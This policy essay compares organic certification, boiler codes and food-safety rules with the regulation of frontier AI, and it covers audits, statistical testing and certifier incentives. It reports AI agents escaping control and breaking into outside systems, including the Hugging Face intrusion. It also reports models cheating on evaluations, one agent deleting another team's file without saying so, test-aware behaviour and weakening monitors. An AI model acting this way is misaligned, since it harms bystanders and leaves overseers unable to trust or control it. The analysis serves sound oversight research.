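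European AI law has developed in the opposite order from the organic rules of 1991, whose drafters could borrow from crop rules that farmers already followed. For high-risk AI, legislators adopted the duties first, then commissioned the standards, and had to postpone the duties when the standards were late. The organic rules on livestock are a closer match, because legislators had also promised those before practitioners agreed on what they should be, and missed the deadline.

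The biggest difference is who controls the content. Organic associations lost the power to set the legal minimum, and a farmer who disliked a rule could not replace it with a milder one. CEN and CENELEC still write the harmonised standards, though the Commission can refuse to recognise them. The American states leave the content largely to each developer. The EU's code of practice comes closest to a common public definition for frontier models, since it applies the same list of risks and procedures to every signatory. But companies can decline to sign it, and those that sign still propose their own limits.

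When the Illinois audits begin in 2028, auditors will have to check each client against that client's own rules, which the client can rewrite before the next visit. An organic inspector in the EU, by contrast, can use the same legal rules on every dairy farm.

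## Can rules built around a voluntary label protect people who never bought the product?

A conventional farmer in the EU may spray a field of carrots with synthetic weedkiller and sell the crop, as long as nobody calls it organic. Under the organic regulation's *Chapter IV Labelling*, a product counts as being described as organic if a label, advertisement or commercial document suggests to the purchaser that the producer followed the regulation.

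Organic law applies only to products sold as organic, while a general duty binds everyone who does a certain thing, whatever they say about it. Farmers are subject to both. For example, every dairy farmer must wait a set period after treating a cow with antibiotics before selling its milk, and organic law doubles that period. Conventional carrots must also stay within legal limits for pesticide residues. People who buy conventional food therefore already have some legal protection, and organic law offers something extra to those who want it. If legislators copied only organic law for AI, they would have rules for the label without the general law that protects everyone else.

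### Why a label might miss the riskiest developers

The objection to an AI safety label on the organic model can be set out in five steps:

1. A label changes what producers do because buyers pay more for labelled goods.
2. Buyers pay mostly for things they value themselves, such as milk from cows that grazed outdoors.
3. The worst harms from AI would fall largely on outsiders. Criminals could use a model to attack a hospital that never bought it, and a disease made with a model's help would spread to people who had never heard of the developer.
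4. Customers therefore won't pay the full cost of preventing these harms.
5. A developer that takes few precautions would have to change the most to earn the label. It can save the money, do without the label and carry on.

Suppose safer testing would cost a developer $50 million and prevent an expected $200 million of damage, a tenth of which would fall on its own customers. Customers who considered only their own losses would pay up to $20 million for the improvement. That would leave the developer $30 million short, so it might not do the testing, even though society would gain a net $150 million.

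In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) worried about the same gap between private and public interests. They thought voluntary certification might help but would probably not be enough unless a government authority could punish developers or license their models. Several of them worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which such an authority would supervise.

Organic shoppers also pay for the welfare of cows and for cleaner groundwater, from which they may gain nothing, so the objection makes them sound more selfish than they are. But after more than thirty years of legal protection for the label, only about 11% of EU farmland is organic. That is enough for shoppers who want organic milk, because the conventional milk other people buy doesn't make theirs any worse. A hospital that wants to be safe from AI-assisted attacks, however, needs every capable developer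 to be careful, because one careless developer can be enough to make an attack possible.

### Who paid for the break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on experimental versions of the company's models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models that its users download. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to the police. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity, and apologised for any disruption.

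Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. The lack of intent may affect whether anyone is prosecuted, but it doesn't reduce the cost of the clean-up.

The known damage was modest and fell mainly on people outside OpenAI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the intruders accessed five datasets belonging to Hugging Face's customers. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, product functionality or service availability, apparently referring to its own customers and products. A ChatGPT subscriber would have had no reason to notice the incident, or to pay more for a chatbot whose maker tested its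 models more carefully.

If OpenAI's products had carried a safety label at the time, it would have told buyers about the models on sale, but the trouble did not start with those models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during experiments and training. An inspector could therefore have found every safeguard in the released models working.

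Hugging Face ran into such safeguards while defending itself. Its staff tried to use commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, but the providers' filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. The staff then used an openly available model on their own computers.

A label for the whole company, including its test facilities, would have had a better chance of preventing the break-in. Brundage and colleagues recommend audits this broad because a model can cause harm even if the developer never releases it. Inspectors could then have asked how OpenAI isolated its experiments and who was watching them. But the label would have been voluntary, so OpenAI could have declined it, or given it up after failing an inspection and continued the experiments.

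### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under two laws, one much more like organic law than the other.

The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. This accusation depends on what the company said, much as an organic fraud case depends on the label, so a developer that had promised nothing would be harder to sue for deception.

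California Attorney General Bonta also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, which in California means interference with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people. This claim doesn't require anyone to have bought a product or believed a promise. Bonta argues that people who rely on computers connected to the internet should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from a developer's unsafe experiments. This duty is general but vague, and a judge would have to decide after the event which precautions OpenAI should have taken.

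Bonta wants the court to order the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC to end the alleged practices, repay money improperly obtained, give up any resulting profits, and each pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more to the company than those penalties.

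Xinhua reports that during the investigation, OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta could subpoena information, whereas a private certifier could only have refused the certificate. He complains that OpenAI still withheld much of what he demanded.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California appeared to be singling out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also spoke about the company's new safeguards and published reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If he is right that the problem is general, that is a reason for a rule that binds every developer, since a judgment against OpenAI would not directly bind its competitors.

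### Can buyers and insurers force developers to join?

A legally voluntary label can still be hard to refuse if large customers insist on it, as American grocery and fast-food chains did with HACCP, a method for controlling hazards in food production. Food Engineering, a trade magazine, reports that these chains stopped dealing with suppliers that had no food safety plan.

A burger chain has a reason to insist on safe beef, because contaminated beef would poison its own customers. A bank that buys an AI model will ask whether the model protects the bank's data and gives its clients sound advice. It has less reason to ask whether the developer's experiments might disrupt another company.

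Banks are also possible targets of AI-assisted attacks, so they have some interest in developers being careful. But a bank can put pressure only on its own suppliers. If ten developers pose equal risks to a bank and it demands a certificate from the one it buys from, that developer may become safer, but the other nine remain just as dangerous. The bank would pay the extra cost and get only a small part of the benefit. Many large buyers acting together could achieve more, if enough of them were willing to pay.

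Insurers have a stronger motive to prevent harm, because they pay when something goes wrong. An insurer that covers a developer's liability could demand inspections and charge careless developers more. But liability insurance covers only what the developer legally owes, so an insurer has little reason to prevent harm to outsiders who would lose in court. Insurers can also refuse to cover AI risks. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues urged governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude these risks from their policies. If regulators allow the exclusions, insurers will have much less reason to inspect.

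Brundage and colleagues also want government buyers to require frontier developers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks and undergo audits, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence. These proposals aren't evidence that a certificate has won a developer a contract or lowered its premium. The co-authors include two people from the AI Underwriting Company and one from the certification company UL Solutions. People in both trades evidently take the idea seriously, though their employers could profit from it.

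Public purchasing could work well on developers that want government contracts, especially if the audit covered the whole company. It would not affect developers that sell only to private customers or give their models away.

### A label as a training ground

Supporters of a label can accept all of this and still want one, because it could let certifiers learn their trade before the law requires inspections. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) propose that governments set the results that AI companies must achieve and require the companies to hire private regulators, which would compete for clients under government supervision. Clark and Hadfield suggest that the industry could start such a system voluntarily, as a step towards government oversight.

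Organic farming partly supports this idea, since governments could build on the work of private certifiers in 1991. But legislators never made every farmer follow the organic rules. They did make private safety rules compulsory for everyone in the business for steam boilers and several kinds of food.

### The boiler code

Steam boilers powered American factories in the nineteenth century and often exploded. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, first published in 1881, gives the previous year's toll from the records of the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Cook's *A Century as a Jurisdiction* gives estimates for the early 1900s, and ACHR News has figures for a recent decade.

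| Period | Explosions per year | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 170 | 259 |
| Early 1900s | 300–400 | 400–500 |
| 1992–2001 | Not given separately | About 13 |

Many victims of boiler explosions were workers or passengers, who had no say in which boiler the owner bought. In 1865 three boilers exploded on the steamship Sultana, and more than 1,500 people died. The insurer Hartford began business the following year, and its inspectors examined the boilers it insured. It had a direct interest in preventing explosions because it paid for the damage. In 1888 it wrote boiler standards, which the manufacturers' association adopted a year later, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*.

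Boilers kept exploding despite these private measures. On 10 March 1905, one blew up in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. The state then appointed a five-member Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908, according to *140 Years and Counting* by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional body founded in 1880.

Ohio, Michigan and other states wrote their own boiler rules, and manufacturers had to satisfy each of them. Brennan quotes C.E. Gorton, who campaigned for uniform boiler laws, as saying he had seen a boiler with 22 stamps, one for each state standard.

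In 1911 ASME's president, who also ran a boiler company, proposed a single code. The committee that wrote it included boiler manufacturers, a steel producer, professors and an insurance engineer. ASME published the 114-page code in 1915. Some manufacturers objected to limits on steam pressure, and one Philadelphia engineer accused the society of trying to sabotage his company, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*.

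The code had no legal force until states adopted it. Cook reproduces a table from 1921 that lists states applying it to new boilers, with the years of their rules:

- **1916:** Ohio and Pennsylvania
- **1917:** California
- **1918:** New Jersey
- **1919:** Missouri
- **1920:** New York and Wisconsin

Manufacturers, users, insurers, unions and city officials helped California prepare its boiler rules. In 1917 the state printed the entire ASME code in its safety orders, and in 1925 it began referring to the code instead and selling it as a separate book. In the three years after adoption, California's largest manufacturer built more boilers than in the previous ten, and 30% more cheaply, although western manufacturers had feared that eastern companies would take over the market.

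Inspectors could check boilers against a numerical standard. The code required new boilers to have a safety factor of at least five, meaning a boiler's bursting pressure had to be at least five times its working pressure. California let owners keep older boilers but made them run many of these at lower pressure. A boiler over twenty years old with a lap seam, a type of joint that could hide cracks, needed a factor of 5.5, so one that would burst at 550 pounds per square inch could run at no more than 100.

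The state gave insurance companies' inspectors certificates of competency and accepted their reports in place of a state inspection, so it did not have to train all the inspectors itself. In December 1919 seven chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which aimed for "one code, one inspector, and one stamp" and sought to make inspectors' qualifications uniform across the country.

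According to ASME, 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province eventually adopted parts of the code by law. Some were slow to act. Alabama didn't pass its boiler law until 2000, according to the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors' *NB-370, National Board Synopsis*.

The code was only part of the reason deaths fell. Electric motors also replaced many steam engines, and steel and welding improved. The comparison is rough, too, because the recent figures include other pressure vessels and cover the whole of North America. But the rules did protect factory workers without requiring them to demand safer boilers.

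### HACCP

Under HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points), a company lists what could make its food dangerous and identifies the steps where it can control each hazard. It then sets a limit for each step, checks that it stays within the limit, and records what it does when something goes wrong. A soup canner, for example, must heat each can long enough to kill the bacteria that cause botulism.

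The American food company Pillsbury developed HACCP for NASA, the US space agency. It began using the method in its own factories after someone found glass in its baby food, according to Food Safety News. At first, few other companies followed. NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone* describes how canned soup then caused two deaths from botulism, and the National Canners Association itself petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for regulations. A contaminated can from one company could discourage shoppers from buying any company's canned food.

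The FDA asked Pillsbury to teach its inspectors. In September 1972 the inspectors had 11 days of lectures and spent 10 days evaluating canning plants, Food Safety Magazine reports. The FDA published rules for low-acid canned food the next year. Botulism outbreaks from commercial cans have since almost disappeared, according to Food Quality & Safety.

For about twenty years, canners were the only food producers that had to follow such rules, though many other companies adopted HACCP voluntarily. In 1993 contaminated hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box made nearly 700 people ill and killed four children. The meat and poultry industries then lobbied for regulation to win back customers. The Department of Agriculture issued a rule in July 1996 and phased it in by plant size. Plants with at least 500 workers had until January 1998 to comply, those with 10 to 499 had until January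 1999, and very small plants had until January 2000 (Federal Register 1996).

Each plant wrote its own HACCP plan, much as an AI developer writes its own safety framework. But the department also set performance standards for Salmonella, and its inspection service, FSIS, tested whether plants met them. A plant could not comply through paperwork alone if too much of its meat carried the bacteria. Salmonella contamination on broiler chickens fell by 56% between 1995 and 2000, according to a 2012 study by Williams and Ebel that Food Safety News cites. Some of that decline might have happened without the new rule, but the timing fits the rule's introduction.

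HACCP is a weaker precedent than the boiler code for protecting outsiders, because the people who fell ill had mostly eaten the food themselves. It is more useful as a model for combining companies' own plans with a public limit.

### Does AI have the same advantages?

Unlike a voluntary label, the frontier AI laws of the EU and three American states bind large developers whether or not those developers claim to be safe. But the laws mostly let each company set its own limits. Whether stricter duties could work depends partly on whether AI shares the conditions that helped safety rules work for boilers and food.

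Boiler engineers had many failures to learn from. By 1920 Hartford had made more than 3.8 million internal inspections and found over 600,000 dangerous defects. AI developers have had incidents too, including the 80 or more that OpenAI acknowledged, but there is no long public record of causes. Nobody would want to wait for hundreds of AI catastrophes before writing a code, so regulators will have to learn more from near misses. For that, they need developers to report incidents in which an agent escaped but did little damage.

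Industry support for AI rules is mixed. Boiler manufacturers wanted to escape conflicting state rules, but AI developers have less of that problem because the three state laws are so similar. AI developers may have more in common with the canners, since one developer's disaster could turn the public against all of them. Anthropic already favours outside governance of every frontier developer. But a developer under strict rules has to worry about rivals abroad, whereas foreign canneries must meet American rules to sell in the United States.

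Borders are a harder problem for AI than for boilers. AI regulators have perhaps a few dozen frontier developers to watch, while inspectors had some 100,000 American boilers in 1890. But a boiler stays in one building, and its explosion harms only people nearby. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them and run the model elsewhere, and AI agents in one country can attack computers in another. A national law can protect non-customers from developers within its reach, but protecting them from other developers would require help from other governments.

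AI safety rules would also have to apply earlier than organic law does. An organic certificate matters only when someone wants to sell, whereas boiler inspectors can stop an owner from starting a boiler. A rule that applied only once a developer released a model would have come too late to protect Hugging Face. The rules would have to cover experiments before release, as the better company-wide audits would.

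Such a duty could follow the meat rule. Developers would keep writing their own plans, but the law would also cap the rate at which agents escape from a test environment, and officials would run some of the tests themselves. Officials could check chickens by having a laboratory test samples for Salmonella, but to check AI agents they would first need a test that predicts how an agent will behave outside the test.

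## Can AI safety be measured and verified as organic production is?

An organic certificate for a dairy farm confirms that an inspector checked the farm's methods and found that they met the organic standard. It contains no measurement of the pesticide in the barley, the nitrate in the groundwater or the health of the people who drink the milk.

The same EU-wide legal limits for pesticide residues apply to organic and conventional food, as the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) explains in *The 2024 European Union report on pesticide residues in food* (2026). Researchers have had to measure the results of organic farming separately to find out what it achieves.

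### Pesticide residues

In 2024, laboratories in the EU, Iceland and Norway tested 86,449 food samples under their national programmes, including 5,939 labelled organic. Subtracting the organic samples from EFSA's totals gives this comparison:

| | Organic | All other samples |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 5,939 | 80,510 |
| With a measurable residue | 19.6% | 43.2% |
| Above the legal limit | 0.9% | 3.5% |

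Officials choose many of these samples because they expect to find residues, so the figures don't represent an average shopping basket. The two columns may also contain different mixtures of foods. But EFSA found lower rates in organic food in every category except animal products. Copper, which organic farmers may use and which is also a feed supplement, explains the exception.

The organic figure looks much worse than the 6.5% that EFSA reported for 2013–2015, at least partly because the method changed. *The 2016 European Union report on pesticide residues in food* explains that the earlier comparison covered only the foods Europeans eat most and a shorter list of pesticides.

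In 2024, laboratories also found acetamiprid, an insecticide that organic farmers may not use, in 2.0% of the organic samples they tested for it. EFSA lists spray drift, contamination in storage and false labelling among the possible causes.

### Nutrients and the environment

Researchers disagree more about nutrition. Alan Dangour and colleagues reviewed 162 studies in 2009, judged only 55 satisfactory in quality, and found no difference in most nutrients between organic and conventional food. In 2012 Crystal Smith-Spangler and colleagues at Stanford pooled 223 studies of food and 17 of people. They found no strong evidence that organic food was more nutritious, although it was less likely to contain pesticide residues.

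Two years later, Marcin Barański and colleagues at Newcastle University reached a more favourable conclusion from 343 publications on crops. Organic crops had more of several groups of antioxidants, from 19% more phenolic acids to 69% more flavanones. They also had 48% less cadmium, a toxic metal. The Newcastle team had more studies and concentrated on antioxidants rather than ordinary vitamins. Critics objected that the team had included weak studies and that nobody had shown the extra antioxidants make people healthier.

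Studies haven't settled whether eating organic food improves people's health. Among about 69,000 French adults, those who ate the most organic food had 25% fewer cancers than those who ate the least, but a British study of 623,000 women found no overall reduction in cancer. People who buy organic food tend to differ from other shoppers in income, diet and smoking, and statisticians can only partly correct for these differences.

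The environmental results depend heavily on the unit of comparison. Hanna Tuomisto and colleagues at Oxford, who pooled 71 European papers in 2012, found that organic farms leached 31% less nitrogen per hectare but 49% more per unit of food. Both figures can be right because organic yields are usually lower. For example, a conventional wheat field that loses 40 kg of nitrogen and yields eight tonnes loses 5 kg per tonne, while an organic field that loses 30 kg and yields five tonnes loses 6 kg per tonne.

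Michael Clark and David Tilman found in 2017 that, per unit of food, organic farming used more land and less energy than conventional farming and emitted similar amounts of greenhouse gas. Sean Tuck and colleagues had found in 2014 that organic farms had about 30% more species of plants and animals than conventional ones. Which method a person prefers may therefore depend on whether they care more about the birds on a particular farm or about feeding a country from as little land as possible.

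### Why organic law could leave this open

Lawmakers only had to decide which methods could be called "organic", so they didn't have to resolve any of these disputes. The 1991 regulation contained no claims about taste, nutrition or health. When the US Department of Agriculture published its organic rule in December 2000, Secretary of Agriculture Dan Glickman called the label a marketing tool and said it was not a statement about food safety.

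They could do this because many buyers want the method itself. Someone who pays extra for milk from cows that grazed outdoors gets what they paid for if the cows grazed, even if the milk is no healthier.

Legislators can bind AI developers to procedures in the same way, and California, New York and Illinois have already done so. But hardly anyone wants safety testing for its own sake. If a developer tests a model for three months and the model then helps someone make a weapon, the law has largely failed to achieve its purpose. An AI safety law can start with procedures whose benefits are uncertain, but unlike organic law, it needs evidence that those procedures reduce harm.

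### How an inspector could check a developer's procedures

Much of the organic inspector's method would work at an AI company. If companies were required to test every model before release, an inspector could compute a digital fingerprint of the released model's file and look for it in the test records, much as an organic inspector traces a delivery of barley back to the field. If the fingerprint is missing, the company may have tested an earlier version. The inspector could then repeat a few of the tests to see whether the results match.

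The inspector could adapt the mass balance to find experiments that the company left out of its records. Suppose the company has 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days. If its records account for 8.4 million, it has to explain the other 600,000. Some chips will have been broken or idle. The check would work best on large training runs, because an unrecorded experiment with 1,000 chips for a week would use only 7,000 chip-days and could easily go unnoticed among the 600,000.

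To assess the security of model weights, the inspector could compare the list of people allowed to copy them with the list of people who had opened the files, and check how quickly former employees lost access. Outside specialists could also try to steal a dummy file. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors see how a company allocates its computing power, read its governance records and interview its staff.

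Incident reports are harder to check because the inspector is looking for what is missing from them. AI agents do leave transcripts of their messages and actions, which a company can search on a very large scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems.

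The scan had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed these in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

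This is encouraging evidence that an inspector would have something to inspect. But a break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and a duty to report incidents within days does little about those the developer hasn't found. One Claude model also had to find the misconduct of others, which is awkward. An outside inspector could measure how well such a search works by hiding known examples among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

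A determined company could still deceive its inspectors. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit and say auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest. They don't consider the top two levels feasible yet. Farms can also deceive inspectors to some extent, since a yearly visit can't rule out hidden use of prohibited fertiliser, but the consequences are smaller.

### Why good procedures may not prevent harm

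Some procedures are obviously connected to a particular harm. If thieves can't copy a model's weights, they can't remove its safeguards and run it on their own computers. Reporting incidents lets other developers fix the same weakness. A duty to "run tests" has a much less direct connection, because its value depends on which tests the company runs and what it does about the results.

Organic law lists permitted substances, but AI developers have no comparable agreed list of which training methods are safe or which safeguards are sufficient. An inspector can confirm that a company held a review meeting before a release, but nobody has shown how much such a meeting lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

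Better evidence would also be harder to collect for AI safety than for farming. EFSA could compare thousands of organic samples with tens of thousands of non-organic ones. Researchers testing whether a particular safety practice works would have perhaps a dozen frontier developers to compare, and these differ in many other ways and keep changing their practices.

A procedure that works on one model may not work on the next. The newest entries in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of safety tests, include five models dated between 10 and 18 November 2026, three from Google and two from OpenAI. An inspector who came once a year would miss most models. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading "within days or weeks", so they want auditors to monitor fast-changing systems continuously and withdraw findings whose assumptions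 no longer hold.

Developers also revise the rules. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since the previous report in its thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for models that can automate AI research. Some of these changes may be improvements, but they make successive reports hard to compare.

Governments are much slower. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) summarises workshops on what AI could learn from standards in other industries. Speakers reported that a US workplace safety rule can take 10 to 12 years to complete. At that pace, a rule begun when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would be finished between 2032 and 2034. The report also warns that a standard tied to one kind of AI system may not stay useful for long, and recommends that agencies retest systems as they change.

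A rule can last longer if it describes a result. For example, "The agent must not leave the test environment" would make sense for almost any model. But officials need a way to show that a model meets the rule.

### Three million clean trials

A safety test can show quite quickly that a model often fails, but showing that it almost never fails takes far more trials.

Suppose a model fails each trial with probability p. The chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it passes all n, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have made that result less than 5% likely. The highest remaining rate solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n.

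| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 43 | 7% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

The table starts at 43 because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran one of its cybersecurity tests that many times in 2026. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Forty-three runs were enough to reveal a problem that occurred about a fifth of the time, but if all of them had gone well, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 7%.

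The break-ins that Anthropic found in its own records were much rarer, at three in roughly 141,000 transcripts, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, a tester who did 1,000 runs would have a 98% chance of seeing no break-ins.

One failure per million tasks may still be too many. If agents carried out ten million tasks a day, that rate would mean about ten failures daily. That might be acceptable if a failure meant a deleted file, but not if it meant an attack on a hospital. If one failure occurs during testing, the number of trials needed to show that the rate is below one in a million rises to about 4.7 million, including the failed one.

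Three million short trials at a dollar each would cost three million dollars, which frontier developers could afford. Trials in which an agent works for hours would cost far more, and strictly speaking the developer has to restart the count whenever it changes the model.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which is often untrue. A tester who asks the same question 1,000 times learns a lot about that question and little about others. Misuse makes this worse because attackers look for weak points and return to them. In one Gray Swan tally, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times (2.8%). Only 1,179 of those people succeeded at all, averaging 133 successes each, probably because many found a trick that worked and reused it. A developer would learn very little about what such people could do from three million ordinary questions.

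### Testing the parts instead

A developer can reduce the number of trials by testing each layer of protection separately. Suppose an agent tries to leave its test environment in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks, and a monitoring program misses fewer than one in 1,000 such attempts. If the two failures are independent, an undetected escape happens in fewer than one task in a million. Establishing each rate takes about 3,000 clean trials, so the developer needs about 6,000 rather than three million. Its confidence that both bounds hold would be slightly lower, at about 90%.

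Developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Such monitoring is the most promising answer to rare failures, but the agent's failure and the monitor's may well not be independent. If a more capable agent is better both at escaping and at hiding the attempt, the monitor will fail when it is most needed. The organic control system had the same problem when one good forgery satisfied several checks at once. AISI's tests indicate that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

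Some steps between a model's output and actual harm can't be tested. Researchers can count how often a model gives dangerous chemical advice, but they can't run an experiment to see how often someone then carries out an attack. They have to estimate that rate from expert judgment and a small number of past cases.

### When a test differs from real use

Even three million trials without a failure would prove little about real use if the model behaves differently in tests. AISI found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test.

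This doesn't prove that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic published figures on the suspicion but little on its effect. In 43% of the transcripts from one of Anthropic's audits of the model, the model's internal signals connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 32% to 36% for earlier models. Cheema complains that readers can't tell whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists the possibility that such awareness is more common than it believes.

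A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. After Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through the software they used, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the AISI test in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only part of the simulation. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

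Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model seems to think that nothing is real. An agent that attacks someone it takes for a simulation could make the same mistake when deployed. Good behaviour under the same conditions deserves less trust, because an agent that behaves well when it expects to be examined may stop once it no longer expects this.

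Models also cheat on tests of their abilities. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In cybersecurity tasks, a model is supposed to find a hidden string of text by exploiting a particular weakness. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in one study tried shortcuts or prohibited actions instead, with a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

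A tester who doesn't notice the cheating may credit the model with a skill it doesn't have. A regulator who relied on the score could then restrict a fairly harmless model. NIST expects the problem to grow if more capable models find new ways to cheat. NIST counted cases by running an automated search of old test transcripts and having people confirm each case of successful cheating. The human check protects against false positives, but NIST acknowledges that the search could have missed some cases.

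More realistic tests would help, but they can be dangerous. AISI had given its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents used it against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and resumed most of its testing around the end of September 2026. AISI now controls internet access more tightly, watches tests as they run and has reconsidered how it designs them. These changes protect bystanders, but restricting internet access also makes the tests less realistic, so an agent may more easily guess that it is being tested.

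Testers also often switch off safeguards that the public version will have. Both the AISI test and the four Anthropic incidents involved models without their usual protection against cyber misuse. This makes sense for learning what a model could do if someone got past the safeguards, but it doesn't show how the released product will behave. An inspector would need to test the model both with and without the safeguards.

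### How widely models differ on one test

Tests can still be useful for comparing models. To measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, Gray Swan ran 20 models through the same 25 scenarios. On average, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The worst result was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Faisal also describes an agent that had to free up space on a shared system, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

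The worst model thus cheated almost eighty times as often as the best. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, so a law could, for example, prohibit a company from selling an agent that cheats in more than 5% of runs on an approved test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. An official test would need the same protection, or developers could train their models to pass it without making them more honest elsewhere.

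But the best score, 0.8%, does not prove safety against catastrophic failures. That rate is 8,000 times one in a million, and cheating at office work differs from helping to make a weapon. Tests like this could support an outcome standard for common, moderately harmful behaviour, but regulators would still have to rely on procedures, tests of separate safeguards and expert judgment for the rarest and worst outcomes.

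### Farms and AI developers compared

Mistakes in organic inspection usually do less harm than mistakes in AI inspection, and officials can correct many of them afterwards. An AI developer can correct some mistakes too, but nobody can recall a model once other people have copied its weights. An inspection system for AI would therefore have to find the worst violations before they cause harm, and these are the hardest to find in advance.

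| | Organic production | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Object inspected | Fields, animals, stores and accounts | Models, test records, computer security and company decisions |
| Physical trace | Goods have weight, and some banned substances leave residues | Training uses chips and electricity, but a thief can copy a model without removing the original |
| Stability of the rule | The EU has required two years of conversion for annual crops since 1991 | Anthropic published five versions of its safety framework between February and July 2026 |
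| Cost of a missed violation | Mostly money lost by shoppers and honest farmers | Anything from a modest clean-up to many deaths, often among people who never bought the product |
| Reversibility | Officials can remove the label, and the farmer can convert the land again | A developer can switch off a model it hosts, but cannot recall copied weights or undo deaths |

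## Who could certify AI developers, and who would check the certifiers?

When governments took over organic inspection in the early 1990s, several could approve certifiers that had visited farms for years. The EU's control bodies and public inspectors now inspect more than 381,000 organic farmers between them. Frontier AI has perhaps a dozen large developers, and only a few organisations have staff who could competently audit one.

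AI auditors have few easy clients to learn from, because a small AI company's models don't pose the dangers that an auditor needs to understand. A new farm inspector, by contrast, can start with small vegetable growers before inspecting a grain trader with suppliers in six countries.

### What a dozen clients do to an auditor

Suppose a control body has 1,000 clients that pay equal fees. If it refuses one a certificate and loses that client, its income falls by 0.1%. If four auditors shared twelve AI developers equally, each would have three clients, and refusing one could cost an auditor a third of its income. It might then have to dismiss specialists whom it could not easily hire back, so it would have a reason to grant the certificate even if the developer made no threats.

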